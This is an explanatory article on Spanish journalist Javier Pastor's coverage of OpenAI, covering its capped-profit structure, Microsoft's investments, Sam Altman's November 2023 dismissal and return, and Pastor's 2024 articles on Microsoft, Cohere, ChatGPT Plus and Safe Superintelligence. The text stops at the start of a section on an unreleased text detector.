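# Javier Pastor on OpenAI, Sam Altman and the November 2023 board crisis

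## Javier Pastor, Xataka and OpenAI before November 2023

Javier Pastor is a Spanish technology journalist who writes about OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, for the news site Xataka. OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity. It later set up a commercial arm and took billions of dollars from Microsoft, but the charity's directors stayed in charge. In November 2023 those directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within days. Pastor has followed the company's turn towards business, its need for Microsoft's money and computers, and how its promises about safety relate to what it sells. Much of the argument about that week in November depends on an odd arrangement of ownership and control that dates from 2019.

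### Pastor and Xataka

Pastor is a senior writer at Xataka On, the English-language edition of Xataka. In his profile there, he calls himself a computer scientist turned tech journalist who specialises in hardware, operating systems and cryptocurrencies. He says he likes writing about technology so much that he also does it on a personal blog, Incognitosis. He does not list artificial intelligence as a speciality, though he often writes about it. Of the 64 headlines under his name between 23 April and 6 August 2024, ten name OpenAI or ChatGPT. The rest cover a wide range of subjects, including solid-state drives, VPNs, a forgotten crypto wallet and a passing asteroid.

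Xataka is a Spanish-language technology news site. Its owner, the media group Webedia, says the site is more than 20 years old and, in a write-up of an awards ceremony, puts its reach at over 40 million users worldwide. Xataka On is the site's first publication in English and has its own editor in chief, Jody Serrano, who came from Gizmodo and The Messenger. It runs adapted versions of Xataka's Spanish articles, so the exact wording of an English sentence under Pastor's name may be partly an editor's. Two other Javiers, Javier Lacort and Javier Márquez, also cover OpenAI for Xataka, and their articles could be mistaken for his.

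Two pieces from September 2026 give some idea of how much of Pastor's work on OpenAI is original reporting. Both start with one person who has a tie to the company, and Pastor's own part is to explain and comment. *Mi Dot es básicamente una extensión de mí* ("My Dot is basically an extension of me") (Pastor, 2026) is about Dots, a service of AI agents that OpenAI had just announced, and is built around Derrick Choi, an OpenAI employee who had been using the service for some time. *La nueva idea de uno de los creadores de ChatGPT* (Pastor, 2026) starts with Diogo Almeida, a former OpenAI researcher who has a new venture. The second piece also shows why Pastor's headlines need care. Almeida is one of ChatGPT's creators in the headline, but in the text Pastor describes him more modestly as a co-author of InstructGPT, a study of how to train language models by reinforcement.

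Two articles are a small sample, but the 2024 headlines fit the same pattern. Three of them contain "reportedly" or "allegedly", which writers use to mark news that someone else broke. When Pastor plainly has first-hand knowledge, the subject is usually a device or a program, such as an iMac he reviewed or a 5K monitor he has used for years. On OpenAI, then, he looks mostly like a commentator, and the things to test in his articles are his judgement and his handling of other people's facts.

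The earliest piece on the list is the iMac review of 23 April 2024, five months after the board dismissed Altman. Pastor therefore wrote everything on the list already knowing how the crisis had ended, so none of it shows that he predicted the outcome. His later articles are also a poor guide to what he made of ChatGPT and the Microsoft deal at the time, in Spanish at Xataka or on Incognitosis. The facts he would later comment on are much better documented, largely because other reporters obtained the paperwork.

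### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI grew out of concern about Google. In July 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, hosted a private dinner in Menlo Park, California, for a group that included Elon Musk and the engineer Greg Brockman. Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that the guests thought most likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. According to Jeremy Kahn (2023) in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, they met to discuss a rival laboratory that would keep Google from monopolising the technology. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in The Week's *OpenAI*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

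The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit and promised in its first public post to develop AI for the good of everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The charter puts this in legal terms, stating that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest, and a company's directors normally owe it to the company and its shareholders. *Our structure*, OpenAI's current account of itself, gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without the earlier clause about financial return.

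OpenAI was short of money almost from the start. Data Center Dynamics and many other outlets reported that Musk, Altman, the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud business and others had pledged $1 billion, but Kahn found in tax records that the charity received only a fraction of that. Its costs were also growing. Training large neural networks cost tens of millions of dollars in computing, and OpenAI had to rent computing power, while Google could run experiments in its own data centres. Good researchers were expensive too, and Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, earned more than $1.9 million in 2016.

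Musk, the largest early donor, reduced his commitment in early 2018 and left the board. OpenAI attributed this to a conflict of interest with Tesla, his car company, which was becoming more interested in AI. Altman told Wired the following year that the money OpenAI's mission required was "much more gigantic than I originally thought".

In March 2019 he announced the remedy, a for-profit company called OpenAI LP that could take money from investors but was under the charity's control.

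The board of OpenAI's founding charity sat at the top of the structure and controlled the for-profit company below it. OpenAI maintains that the for-profit "has always been governed and controlled by the nonprofit". The board also kept control of OpenAI's intellectual property and could dismiss the chief executive. Investors and employees acquired a claim on the company's future profits but had no say over the directors, because a charity has no shareholders. OpenAI deliberately departed from the ordinary arrangement, in which the people who put up the capital choose the board.

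Investors also had to accept a cap on their returns, hence the name capped-profit company. For the first round of backers, which included Khosla Ventures and a charitable foundation of Hoffman's, the cap was 100 times the original investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake's share of profits came to $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

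If the stake in the same example earns only $400 million, forty times the investment, the investor keeps all of it and the nonprofit gets nothing from that stake. A cap of 100 times the investment changes who gets the money only if the company succeeds on a scale that hardly any company ever has. Below the cap, the stake works like any other investment, with the usual pressure to make a profit.

Jeremy Kahn (2019) reported OpenAI's answer to this in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. The company believed AGI would be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity at large. Four years later, Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, told Kahn that "AGI is just silly". If Recht was right, the early backers would probably never have reached the cap, and it would have protected very little. The board's control was the more serious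 safeguard because it applied from the first day, whatever the company earned.

### What Microsoft bought

In July 2019, four months after the new for-profit company appeared, Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. In return, Microsoft received a stake that Brockman, by then OpenAI's chairman, described as "significant but not majority". The deal also made Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the preferred platform for OpenAI's research, so some of the money was likely to return to Microsoft as payment for computing. The two companies agreed to develop new supercomputers together, and Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling whatever OpenAI invented short of AGI.

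That last term seems to conflict with the purpose of a charity founded to keep AI out of corporate hands. Kahn raised this with Brockman, who saw no contradiction. He said OpenAI could license a technology but had no obligation to, and would refuse any licence that went against its mission. This is a good reply in principle, but it is harder to refuse a customer when one needs the money, and OpenAI would soon need more.

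Microsoft invested again in 2021, without much publicity. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its staff had doubts. Early testers had not known what to talk to it about, and Brockman admitted that he was unsure it would work. More than a million people tried it within five days. In January 2023, Dina Bass (2023) of Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investing another $10 billion. Techlife News' *Microsoft Invests Billions in ChatGPT-Maker OpenAI* (2023) noted that Microsoft gave no exact figure, announcing only a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment". Kahn, who had seen OpenAI's documents, wrote of "as much as" $10 billion and a total of $13 billion, including $2 billion that was previously undisclosed. The total adds up if the $2 billion was the 2021 investment.

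The same documents set out who would get OpenAI's profits, and in what order:

1. OpenAI's first investors recover the capital they put in.
2. Microsoft takes 75% of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft's share drops to 49% until it has made a profit of $92 billion. The other investors and the employees also take 49%, until they have earned about $150 billion.
4. Once the caps are reached, those shares revert to the nonprofit.

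OpenAI would have to make about $205 billion in profit to reach the last step, leaving aside what the first investors were due. With 75% of the profit going to Microsoft, OpenAI would need to make a little over $17 billion before Microsoft got its money back. At 49%, it would need roughly another $188 billion before Microsoft reached its cap. During the third step, the two shares of 49% leave 2% for anyone else. Kahn summed up the arrangement as OpenAI lending the company to Microsoft for a period that depended on how quickly OpenAI could make money.

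Microsoft's cap was much tighter than the one for the first backers. A profit of $92 billion on $13 billion is about seven times the investment, while the first backers could earn up to a hundred times theirs. OpenAI had said in 2019 that later investors would have different caps, though it would not disclose Microsoft's. This was an improvement on the original promise, but the nonprofit's share still came after a sum that few companies have ever earned.

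OpenAI was far from making a profit. For 2022, it expected revenue of just under $30 million and spending of $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other expenses. Kahn gives the projected net loss as $544.5 million. That is the sum of the three kinds of spending, so the revenue seems not to have been subtracted, and the true figure may be nearer $515 million. Computing and data made up about three quarters of the spending, and Microsoft supplied the computing. OpenAI forecast revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024.

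Microsoft could afford the investment. The $13 billion was about 15% of one year's pre-tax profit, and Microsoft's products were already using OpenAI's technology. Azure customers had access to OpenAI's models. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, ran on OpenAI's Codex model, and the image generator DALL-E powered a new design program and a tool in the Bing search engine. Kahn thought the risk was mainly to OpenAI, because Microsoft's priorities might displace the laboratory's own and drive away the scientists who had made it successful.

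Despite all this money, Microsoft still had no vote on the board, mostly because of OpenAI's structure. Microsoft had bought a claim on the profits of the lower-level company, while the directors sat on the board of the charity above it. In December 2023, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the press, as quoted by Benzinga, that Microsoft owned no part of OpenAI and was simply entitled to a share of its profit distributions. This is narrower than the "significant" stake Brockman described in 2019, though both descriptions can be true if the stake consisted of rights to profit. Shaw also had a reason to play down the stake by then, since regulators were starting to ask whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

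In 2019 Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit board but had not yet taken it. It is unclear why Microsoft left the seat empty, or whether it still had the right to one four years later. A single seat would not have given Microsoft control, but it would have let a representative take part in the board's discussions. Without that seat, the directors could remove Altman without consulting Microsoft, even though it supplied OpenAI's computers and had the first large claim on its profits.

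## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Thursday 16 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three directors who did not work there: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. The other two directors, Altman and chairman Greg Brockman, did not know about the vote.

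### From the dismissal to the new board

On Friday, Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, getting ready to watch a Formula One race, when he joined a video call. Sutskever told him that the board had fired him and would announce it shortly. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Hao interviewed about 260 people for the book, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees.

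Robison reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) that the board publicly explained the firing by saying Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors added that this had hindered their work but gave no example, so readers had to guess what had happened. In *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, the blogger at mjtsai (2023) thought it sounded like "something really bad" and could not tell whether Brockman was involved.

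Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman and announced that he would keep his job, but he resigned. According to a column that AIPressRoom reposted, neither Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, nor the other investors had advance notice. By Saturday evening investors were pressing for Altman's return, as Oreskovic reported in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (2023).

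Altman's supporters were loyal to him, and they also had money at stake. GZERO Media named Thrive Capital, Tiger Global, Khosla Ventures and Sequoia Capital among the investors behind him. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of up to $1 billion of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. When Altman posted on Saturday night that he loved the OpenAI team, hundreds of employees, including Murati and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, liked or reposted the message.

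Altman negotiated with the board over the weekend. He wanted new directors and a new governance structure, but the board refused. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati was planning to rehire him and Brockman in some capacity. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and Sutskever told the staff. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, as Axios noted in *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023).

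Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman join Microsoft* also listed Jakub Pachocki, who had led work on GPT-4, among the new team's leaders. Fortune wrote that Microsoft had "onboarded" Altman, but he returned to OpenAI within two days of the announcement.

On Monday, most of OpenAI's staff threatened in an open letter to the board to leave, and said they might follow Altman to Microsoft, unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Zahn (2023), in *What to know about new OpenAI interim CEO Emmett Shear*, counted about 600 signatures. Insper (2023), a Brazilian business school, later reported about 90% of 780 employees, or roughly 700 people. The counts probably differ because employees kept signing through the day.

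Two of the signatories were surprising. Murati, who had raised concerns about Altman's management with the board, signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志. Sutskever signed three days after delivering the news of the dismissal, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He may have come to think that the dismissal would destroy the company without deciding that his complaints about Altman were false. Other employees also had good reasons to sign, regardless of what Altman had told the board, because a share sale was at risk and they had jobs on offer elsewhere.

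The board gave way late on Tuesday 21 November, and by the next morning Altman was running OpenAI again. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the new board as Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chairman; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. Brockman also returned to the company, but neither he nor Altman immediately regained a board seat.

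### Microsoft's position and Pastor's later reading

This account does not cover what Pastor wrote about the crisis at the time, so it attributes no view of it to him. The closest available comment is from June 2024, in the summary at the top of his article *Microsoft's Agreement With OpenAI Was Only the First Step*. There he argues that Microsoft relies on OpenAI for now but that "everything indicates it will eventually seek autonomy". The summary does not mention the crisis, so any connection between the two is an inference.

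The events of November 2023 support Pastor's view of Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI. Four directors nearly broke up the company that supplied the technology for Microsoft's main AI products, which would give any large customer a reason to develop an alternative. Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and Brockman also showed that it could assemble an alternative quickly, at least in theory.

That week gives little support to the idea that Microsoft wanted to be rid of OpenAI. Nadella's job offer made the staff's threat to resign credible, which helped put Altman back in charge of OpenAI. If Microsoft had preferred to absorb the laboratory, it could have held out for the staff to arrive. Instead, Nadella welcomed the changes to the board, and Microsoft later accepted a nonvoting role on it, according to reports collected by the essayist gwern. So in 2023 Microsoft was trying to make its dependence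 on OpenAI safer, though Pastor's forecast is about what it would do later.

### A dispute over safety

Many people assumed at first that the directors had fired Altman because they thought he was moving too fast with a dangerous technology. Sutskever's reported comments to staff on the Friday gave some support to this view. According to The Information, he answered talk of a coup by saying the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

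Lightcap rejected this reading the next day. In a memo to staff, he wrote that after several conversations with the board he could rule out malfeasance and any cause in OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed the firing to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Lightcap wanted Altman back and needed to calm the company, so his word alone would not settle the matter. But Shear, whom the board had hired to replace Altman, also wrote on X that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

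A rumour about a secret breakthrough revived the theory that Altman was dismissed over safety concerns. Reuters reported that researchers had written to the directors about Q*, an algorithm that could solve grade-school mathematics problems it had not seen in training, and that the letter was one factor in the dismissal. Reuters had not seen the letter. The Decoder also cited a report in The Verge, whose source said the board never received one. According to The Decoder, when The Verge later asked Altman about Q*, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and declined to discuss it. His answer suggests that the project existed but does not connect it to his dismissal, and no good evidence of a connection has emerged since.

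Later reporting has made the plain denials harder to accept in full. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an adaptation of Hao's book in The Atlantic. In that account, Altman appeared to be trying to bypass safety procedures to save time, shortly before his dismissal. Sutskever told three of the directors that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". The directors had also learned of a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, the joint body with Microsoft that approved releases.

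*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes two incidents. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found out that it had approved only one. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board.

Both incidents concern safety, and in both the complaint is that Altman gave the board wrong or incomplete information about which checks had taken place. The board had no laboratory of its own and depended mostly on accurate reports from him. In neither case does a director object that GPT-4 was too dangerous to release, so Lightcap and Shear can be right that there was no quarrel over safety policy, even though safety procedures were among the things the directors thought Altman had misreported.

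### Loss of trust

The directors who left said little about their reasons for firing Altman until May 2024, when Toner gave her account on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*. She said that for years he had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied. As an example, she said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. She also said that he had concealed his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund and had more than once given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. According to Toner, two executives brought the board their own accounts of working under him in October 2023, with screenshots. Xataka On published an article on Toner's account on 30 May, but Márquez wrote both that article and the site's report of Sutskever's departure two weeks earlier, so neither is evidence of what Pastor thought.

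Toner's examples are not equally strong. Altman may honestly have thought ChatGPT's release was too minor to mention to the board, given the staff's own doubts about it. The incorrect report on the GPT-4 approvals is harder to excuse because it was a specific statement that could be checked, and Toner checked it.

The Startup Fund, worth $175 million, invested in young AI companies. Directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned it, so OpenAI's investors would see none of its profits. Altman maintains that he did not benefit from it, and according to a report in gwern's collection, OpenAI removed his ownership in 2024. If he was the owner only on paper, the arrangement cost OpenAI little. But the board had treated him as a director with no financial stake in the company's success, so it needed to know about anything that might call that into question.

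Altman said within days that he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Taylor, speaking for the new board, countered Toner by citing an inquiry that the board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale after Altman's return. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust, and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances as the cause. The lawyers also found that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him. He regained his board seat the day the summary was published. The findings largely match Toner's account of why the board dismissed Altman, but differ on whether her reasons were sufficient.

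Altman had also wanted Toner off the board. In October 2023 she and colleagues had published a paper comparing OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with the caution of its rival Anthropic. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to colleagues about the paper and discussed removing her. In March 2024 he apologised for how he had handled a dispute with a former director, whom he did not name, and said he should have shown more grace.

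The quarrel also affected control of the board, which had six directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could at best tie with the three outsiders. Without Toner, they would have had a three-to-two majority and could have chosen new directors to their liking. Altman seems to have counted on Sutskever, who was by then collecting evidence against him. This helps explain why the directors acted so suddenly and told so few people, though it also means Toner and her colleagues had their own positions to protect.

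Much of the directors' evidence came from Murati. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, she expressed doubts about Altman's leadership to directors, and she, Toner and Sutskever began to document what he did. Murati disputed part of this in 2024, telling staff that she had never approached the board and had only answered directors who asked her. In sworn testimony in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that most of its screenshots came from Murati. He conceded that he had relied on second-hand knowledge for some of the memo. The directors' case therefore rested on fewer independent witnesses than the memo's length might suggest.

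Altman's honesty became news again in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation of about 18,000 words. Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026) described it as a portrait of a chronic liar, and Mother Jones (2026) reported that some former colleagues consider him a pathological one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, gave his verdict in *OpenAI #16* as "No trust." Former colleagues who fell out with Altman are not neutral judges, and a general reputation for lying cannot establish what he told the board in 2022. Still, their complaints closely match the board's original sentence, and some are older than the crisis. Hao reports that after the Microsoft deal of 2019, members of the research team under Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, believed Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman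 had told them.

Loss of trust is the best-supported explanation for the firing. Lightcap, Toner, Sutskever and WilmerHale all describe it, although they disagree about whose fault it was.

### Mission and business

An outsider would first explain the firing by the tension between OpenAI's charitable purpose and its commercial arm, given how the company was built. The columnist in AIPressRoom, after speaking to someone familiar with the board's thinking, concluded that the directors saw themselves as carrying out the safety mission and were not concerned with profits, ChatGPT's growth or keeping Microsoft happy. In their letter, the staff made the starker claim that the directors had told OpenAI's leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

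This position is defensible under OpenAI's charter, but it concerns what the directors were willing to risk and does not explain why they wanted Altman gone. There is also little sign that they objected to selling AI. Shear wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

Commercial interests explain much more about why the dismissal failed. The board lost because the employees could leave, Microsoft could hire them, and investors could withhold the money that made the employees' shares valuable. These groups needed neither a vote nor a court ruling, because OpenAI could not carry on without them.

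Altman was sometimes open with the directors about commercial motives. On 1 October 2022 he emailed them about releasing a model with roughly the abilities of GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the rival company Stability or anyone else did. Willison posted the email in July 2026, after it came out in Musk v. Altman. Altman wrote that such a release would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Having fewer competitors could appeal to both safety-minded directors and investors. All four directors who later voted to dismiss him were on the board when he sent the email.

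## Microsoft, safety and products in Pastor's 2024 articles

Microsoft still relied on OpenAI's technology after the November crisis, but on 13 June 2024 Pastor predicted that it would not accept this for long. He wrote in his headline that Microsoft "(probably)" wanted to get rid of OpenAI. In the article, he credited the idea to The Wall Street Journal and concluded more cautiously that the partnership suited everyone for now but "may not last long".

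### Microsoft's search for alternatives

Most of Pastor's evidence concerned Microsoft's own models. The company had released Phi-3, a model small enough to run on a phone. It had also hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to lead its AI division, and his team was building MAI-1, a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Pastor added that Suleyman's staff used Slack, although Microsoft makes a rival product, Teams.

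Little of this showed that Microsoft could replace OpenAI. A model small enough to run on a phone does a different job from GPT-4, and Pastor called MAI-1 Microsoft's "first GPT-4 competitor" shortly before conceding that nobody knew how capable it was. Suleyman's appointment was better evidence, since Microsoft had little need of him to resell another company's models. But Microsoft could also have hired him as a precaution. That August, the Argentine newspaper El Cronista quoted a Microsoft sales executive who described the company's other AI partnerships as protection in case OpenAI collapsed or another start-up built something better.

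Pastor returned to the subject in early August with *Microsoft and OpenAI Have Been Great Allies, Until Now*. The article has Karen Alfaro's byline, but a note at the end credits Pastor as the author and Xataka as the original publisher, in Spanish. Microsoft had just listed OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report, days after OpenAI launched a search engine. Pastor concluded that both companies were trying to "stop needing each other". An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that nothing had changed and that the two had always expected to compete.

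American regulators were investigating the partnership, and according to El Cronista Microsoft was playing up its rivalry with OpenAI for that reason, a possible motive that Pastor did not mention. Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025) notes that Microsoft had already given up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July. The list of competitors is therefore weak evidence that the two companies had fallen out.

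Later that year, Pastor himself linked Microsoft's plans to the crisis, writing in *Trouble in Partnership Paradise* that the turmoil at OpenAI was "probably one reason" Microsoft wanted an alternative. The article relies on a New York Times report with 19 sources. Navrina Singh, a former Microsoft employee who runs Credo AI, supported this view, telling El Cronista that she did not think Microsoft had a diversification strategy before November 2023. By the end of April 2024, Microsoft had invested in the French start-up Mistral, paid $650 million to Suleyman's company, Inflection, and put $1.5 billion into G42 of Abu Dhabi.

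Eric Boyd, who managed the relationship with OpenAI at Azure, disagreed and said he had seen no particular change of strategy. Phi-2, the predecessor of Phi-3, also came out in December 2023, too soon to be a response to the crisis. Pastor's "probably one reason" therefore seems about right. He was less careful in saying that Microsoft acquired Inflection. Microsoft paid to license Inflection's technology and hired much of its staff, and regulators were asking whether it had chosen this arrangement to avoid a merger review.

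Pastor also reported that, under their contract, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created AGI. This gave Microsoft a stronger reason to build its own models, because it could lose access just when the technology became most valuable, whoever was running OpenAI.

OpenAI was dissatisfied too. It wanted more computing power at lower prices, and some employees said it would be Microsoft's fault if another company reached AGI first. In June 2024 Microsoft let OpenAI sign a deal with Oracle, which Pastor valued at $10 billion. Over the next two years, the two companies removed most of the other restrictions:

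- In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal.
- In October 2025 it gave up that right as well, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.
- In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but no longer an exclusive one, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026).

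Microsoft has been slower to replace OpenAI's models than Pastor's June article suggested. Two years after he described MAI-1 as a competitor to GPT-4, the company was still working towards a model that could take OpenAI's place. In May 2026, The Next Web's *Microsoft is quietly shopping for an OpenAI replacement* cited a Reuters report that Microsoft was approaching AI start-ups about acquisitions and partnerships. It had tried and failed to buy Cursor, which makes a coding tool. By then, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, Suleyman's team had released three models and was aiming for a frontier language model by 2027.

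OpenAI had come to account for 11% of Microsoft's revenue, which Vallejo (2026), another Xataka writer, calls both good and bad news in *OpenAI ya supone el 11% de los ingresos de Microsoft*. Microsoft's revenue that quarter was $92.3 billion, so OpenAI's share would be about $10 billion if the percentage refers to the same period. Boyd had explained in 2024 that OpenAI was attractive to Microsoft because Microsoft still earned money from the computing when a customer chose OpenAI over it.

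Pastor was right that Microsoft would seek autonomy, and it now has much more freedom to use other suppliers. His phrase "get rid of" was too strong, because Microsoft now depends on OpenAI for income as well as technology, and losing a customer of that size would be expensive.

### ChatGPT Plus and Cohere

OpenAI needs so much computing partly because it offers a free version of ChatGPT. In May 2024 it made its new model, GPT-4o, available to everyone, then gave free users several features that had been limited to subscribers, such as web search and file uploads. In *OpenAI Has a Clear Plan on How to Make ChatGPT Plus Succeed*, published on 30 May, Pastor said the free version was now "the bait to lure us into subscribing" to the paid one.

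He stated this without hedging, though he had no figures on how many free users later subscribed and no statement from OpenAI about its plan. His evidence was that free users could send fewer messages to GPT-4o and that only subscribers could generate images or build their own versions of the chatbot. These limits contradict his earlier statement that the free version would have all the features once reserved for subscribers.

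Companies often offer a limited free product to sell a better one, so Pastor's inference is reasonable. OpenAI may also have wanted to keep users from moving to Google, or to spread the benefits of AI as it promises in its charter, but he considers neither possibility. In 2026, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* still gives a price of $20 a month and lists higher usage limits as a benefit. Subscribers also get a broader choice of models again, so the generosity Pastor described has not lasted as well as the limits.

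Five days later, Pastor wrote about Cohere, a Canadian start-up with about 300 employees that sells AI models to businesses and avoids the cost of running a free chatbot. In *Cohere Is Canada's Version of OpenAI for Business*, he explained that customers run the models on their own infrastructure and pay Cohere to use them. Co-founder Aidan Gomez said this brought higher margins "because we're not paying for that compute". Cohere also adapts small models to particular tasks, which makes them cheaper to run. Pastor put the cost at $2 to $4 per million tokens (the word fragments a model processes), compared with $30 to $60 for GPT-4.

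Pastor claims in his headline that Cohere "does the exact opposite of Sam Altman". He quoted Gomez from an interview in Fortune, and Goldman (2024), in *Meet Cohere, Canada’s AI ‘underdog’ that could soon be worth $5 billion*, had already described Cohere in her headline as doing the opposite of OpenAI's every move. The claim is also an exaggeration, because OpenAI was selling to businesses too, and by August 2024 it was building a sales team to reach more of them.

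The article itself is more careful, as Pastor made clear that Cohere's favourable accuracy scores, such as 80.2% on one set of tasks against 78.8% for GPT-4, came from its own tests. He also reported that Cohere's revenue was only $13 million in 2023, while The Information expected OpenAI to bring in up to $5 billion in 2024. He was less careful in comparing Cohere's valuation of $2.29 billion with the money invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, because a company's valuation is not the amount invested in it.

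Pastor thought Cohere had a great chance of becoming relevant but would not predict that its approach would succeed. Two years later the company was still focused on business customers, and its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, called it "a very low drama company" in The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026). Cohere's survival shows that a company could sell language models without a mass-market chatbot, though OpenAI may not have been able to pay for its much more expensive research that way.

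### The May 2024 resignations and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI's critics believed its products were crowding out its safety work. On 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike followed within hours, Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*. The two had led the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI then disbanded the team, according to VentureBeat.

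Leike said that safety culture and processes had taken second place to shiny products, and he joined Anthropic. Altman agreed on X that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Sutskever was more polite. heise online's *OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever leaves the company* quotes his post, in which he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI under its current leaders. His farewell is weak evidence of what he really thought, since he had accused Altman of persistent lying in his memo to the directors. Leike's criticism carries more weight because he had run the work he said OpenAI was neglecting.

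Xataka On lists no article by Pastor about the resignations. In the three days after Sutskever's announcement, Pastor wrote there about Google's new assistant, Microsoft's spending on AI, passkeys and Twitter's change of web address. He may have written about the resignations in Spanish.

On 20 June, in *Ilya Sutskever's New AI Company Has a Clear Goal*, Pastor introduced Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Sutskever founded with the investor Daniel Gross and the former OpenAI engineer Daniel Levy after leaving OpenAI. Pastor mentioned Sutskever's departure but not Leike's complaint or the end of the superalignment team, although both would have helped explain why Sutskever might want his own laboratory.

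Pastor traced the split to a disagreement about speed, in which Altman wanted to release models as soon as possible and Sutskever urged caution. He attributed this explanation to rumours, although WilmerHale's findings and Toner's account, both available by then, pointed to a loss of trust. SSI's founders did not object to speed in general either, as they planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead (VentureBeat). They rejected the pressure to sell, promising "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024).

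Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant safety "like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". Pastor added that Altman had been talking in terms of "trust and safety" in recent years. But the phrase is a standard term at internet companies, as GZERO Media pointed out, usually for moderating content and preventing abuse. Sutskever was distinguishing catastrophic risks from everyday ones, and may not have been aiming the phrase at Altman. Lacort made the more pointed suggestion, in a separate article for Xataka On, that SSI's name was a comment on OpenAI.

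Pastor considered investment in SSI "almost assured" because of the founders' reputations, but he called its goal almost unattainable. He was right about the investment, as Reuters reported in September 2024 that SSI had raised $1 billion. He also saw that Sutskever's definition of safe superintelligence, that it should not harm humanity on a large scale, did not explain how to build it. Fortune also asked how SSI would earn a return for its investors without products to sell, which Pastor did not address. OpenAI had faced the same problem in 2019 and turned to Microsoft.

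### The text detector OpenAI did not release

In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a reliable way to recognise text written by ChatGPT but had not released it. Pastor covered the news on 5 August in *OpenAI Has Developed an AI Text Detector That Works Almost Flawlessly*.

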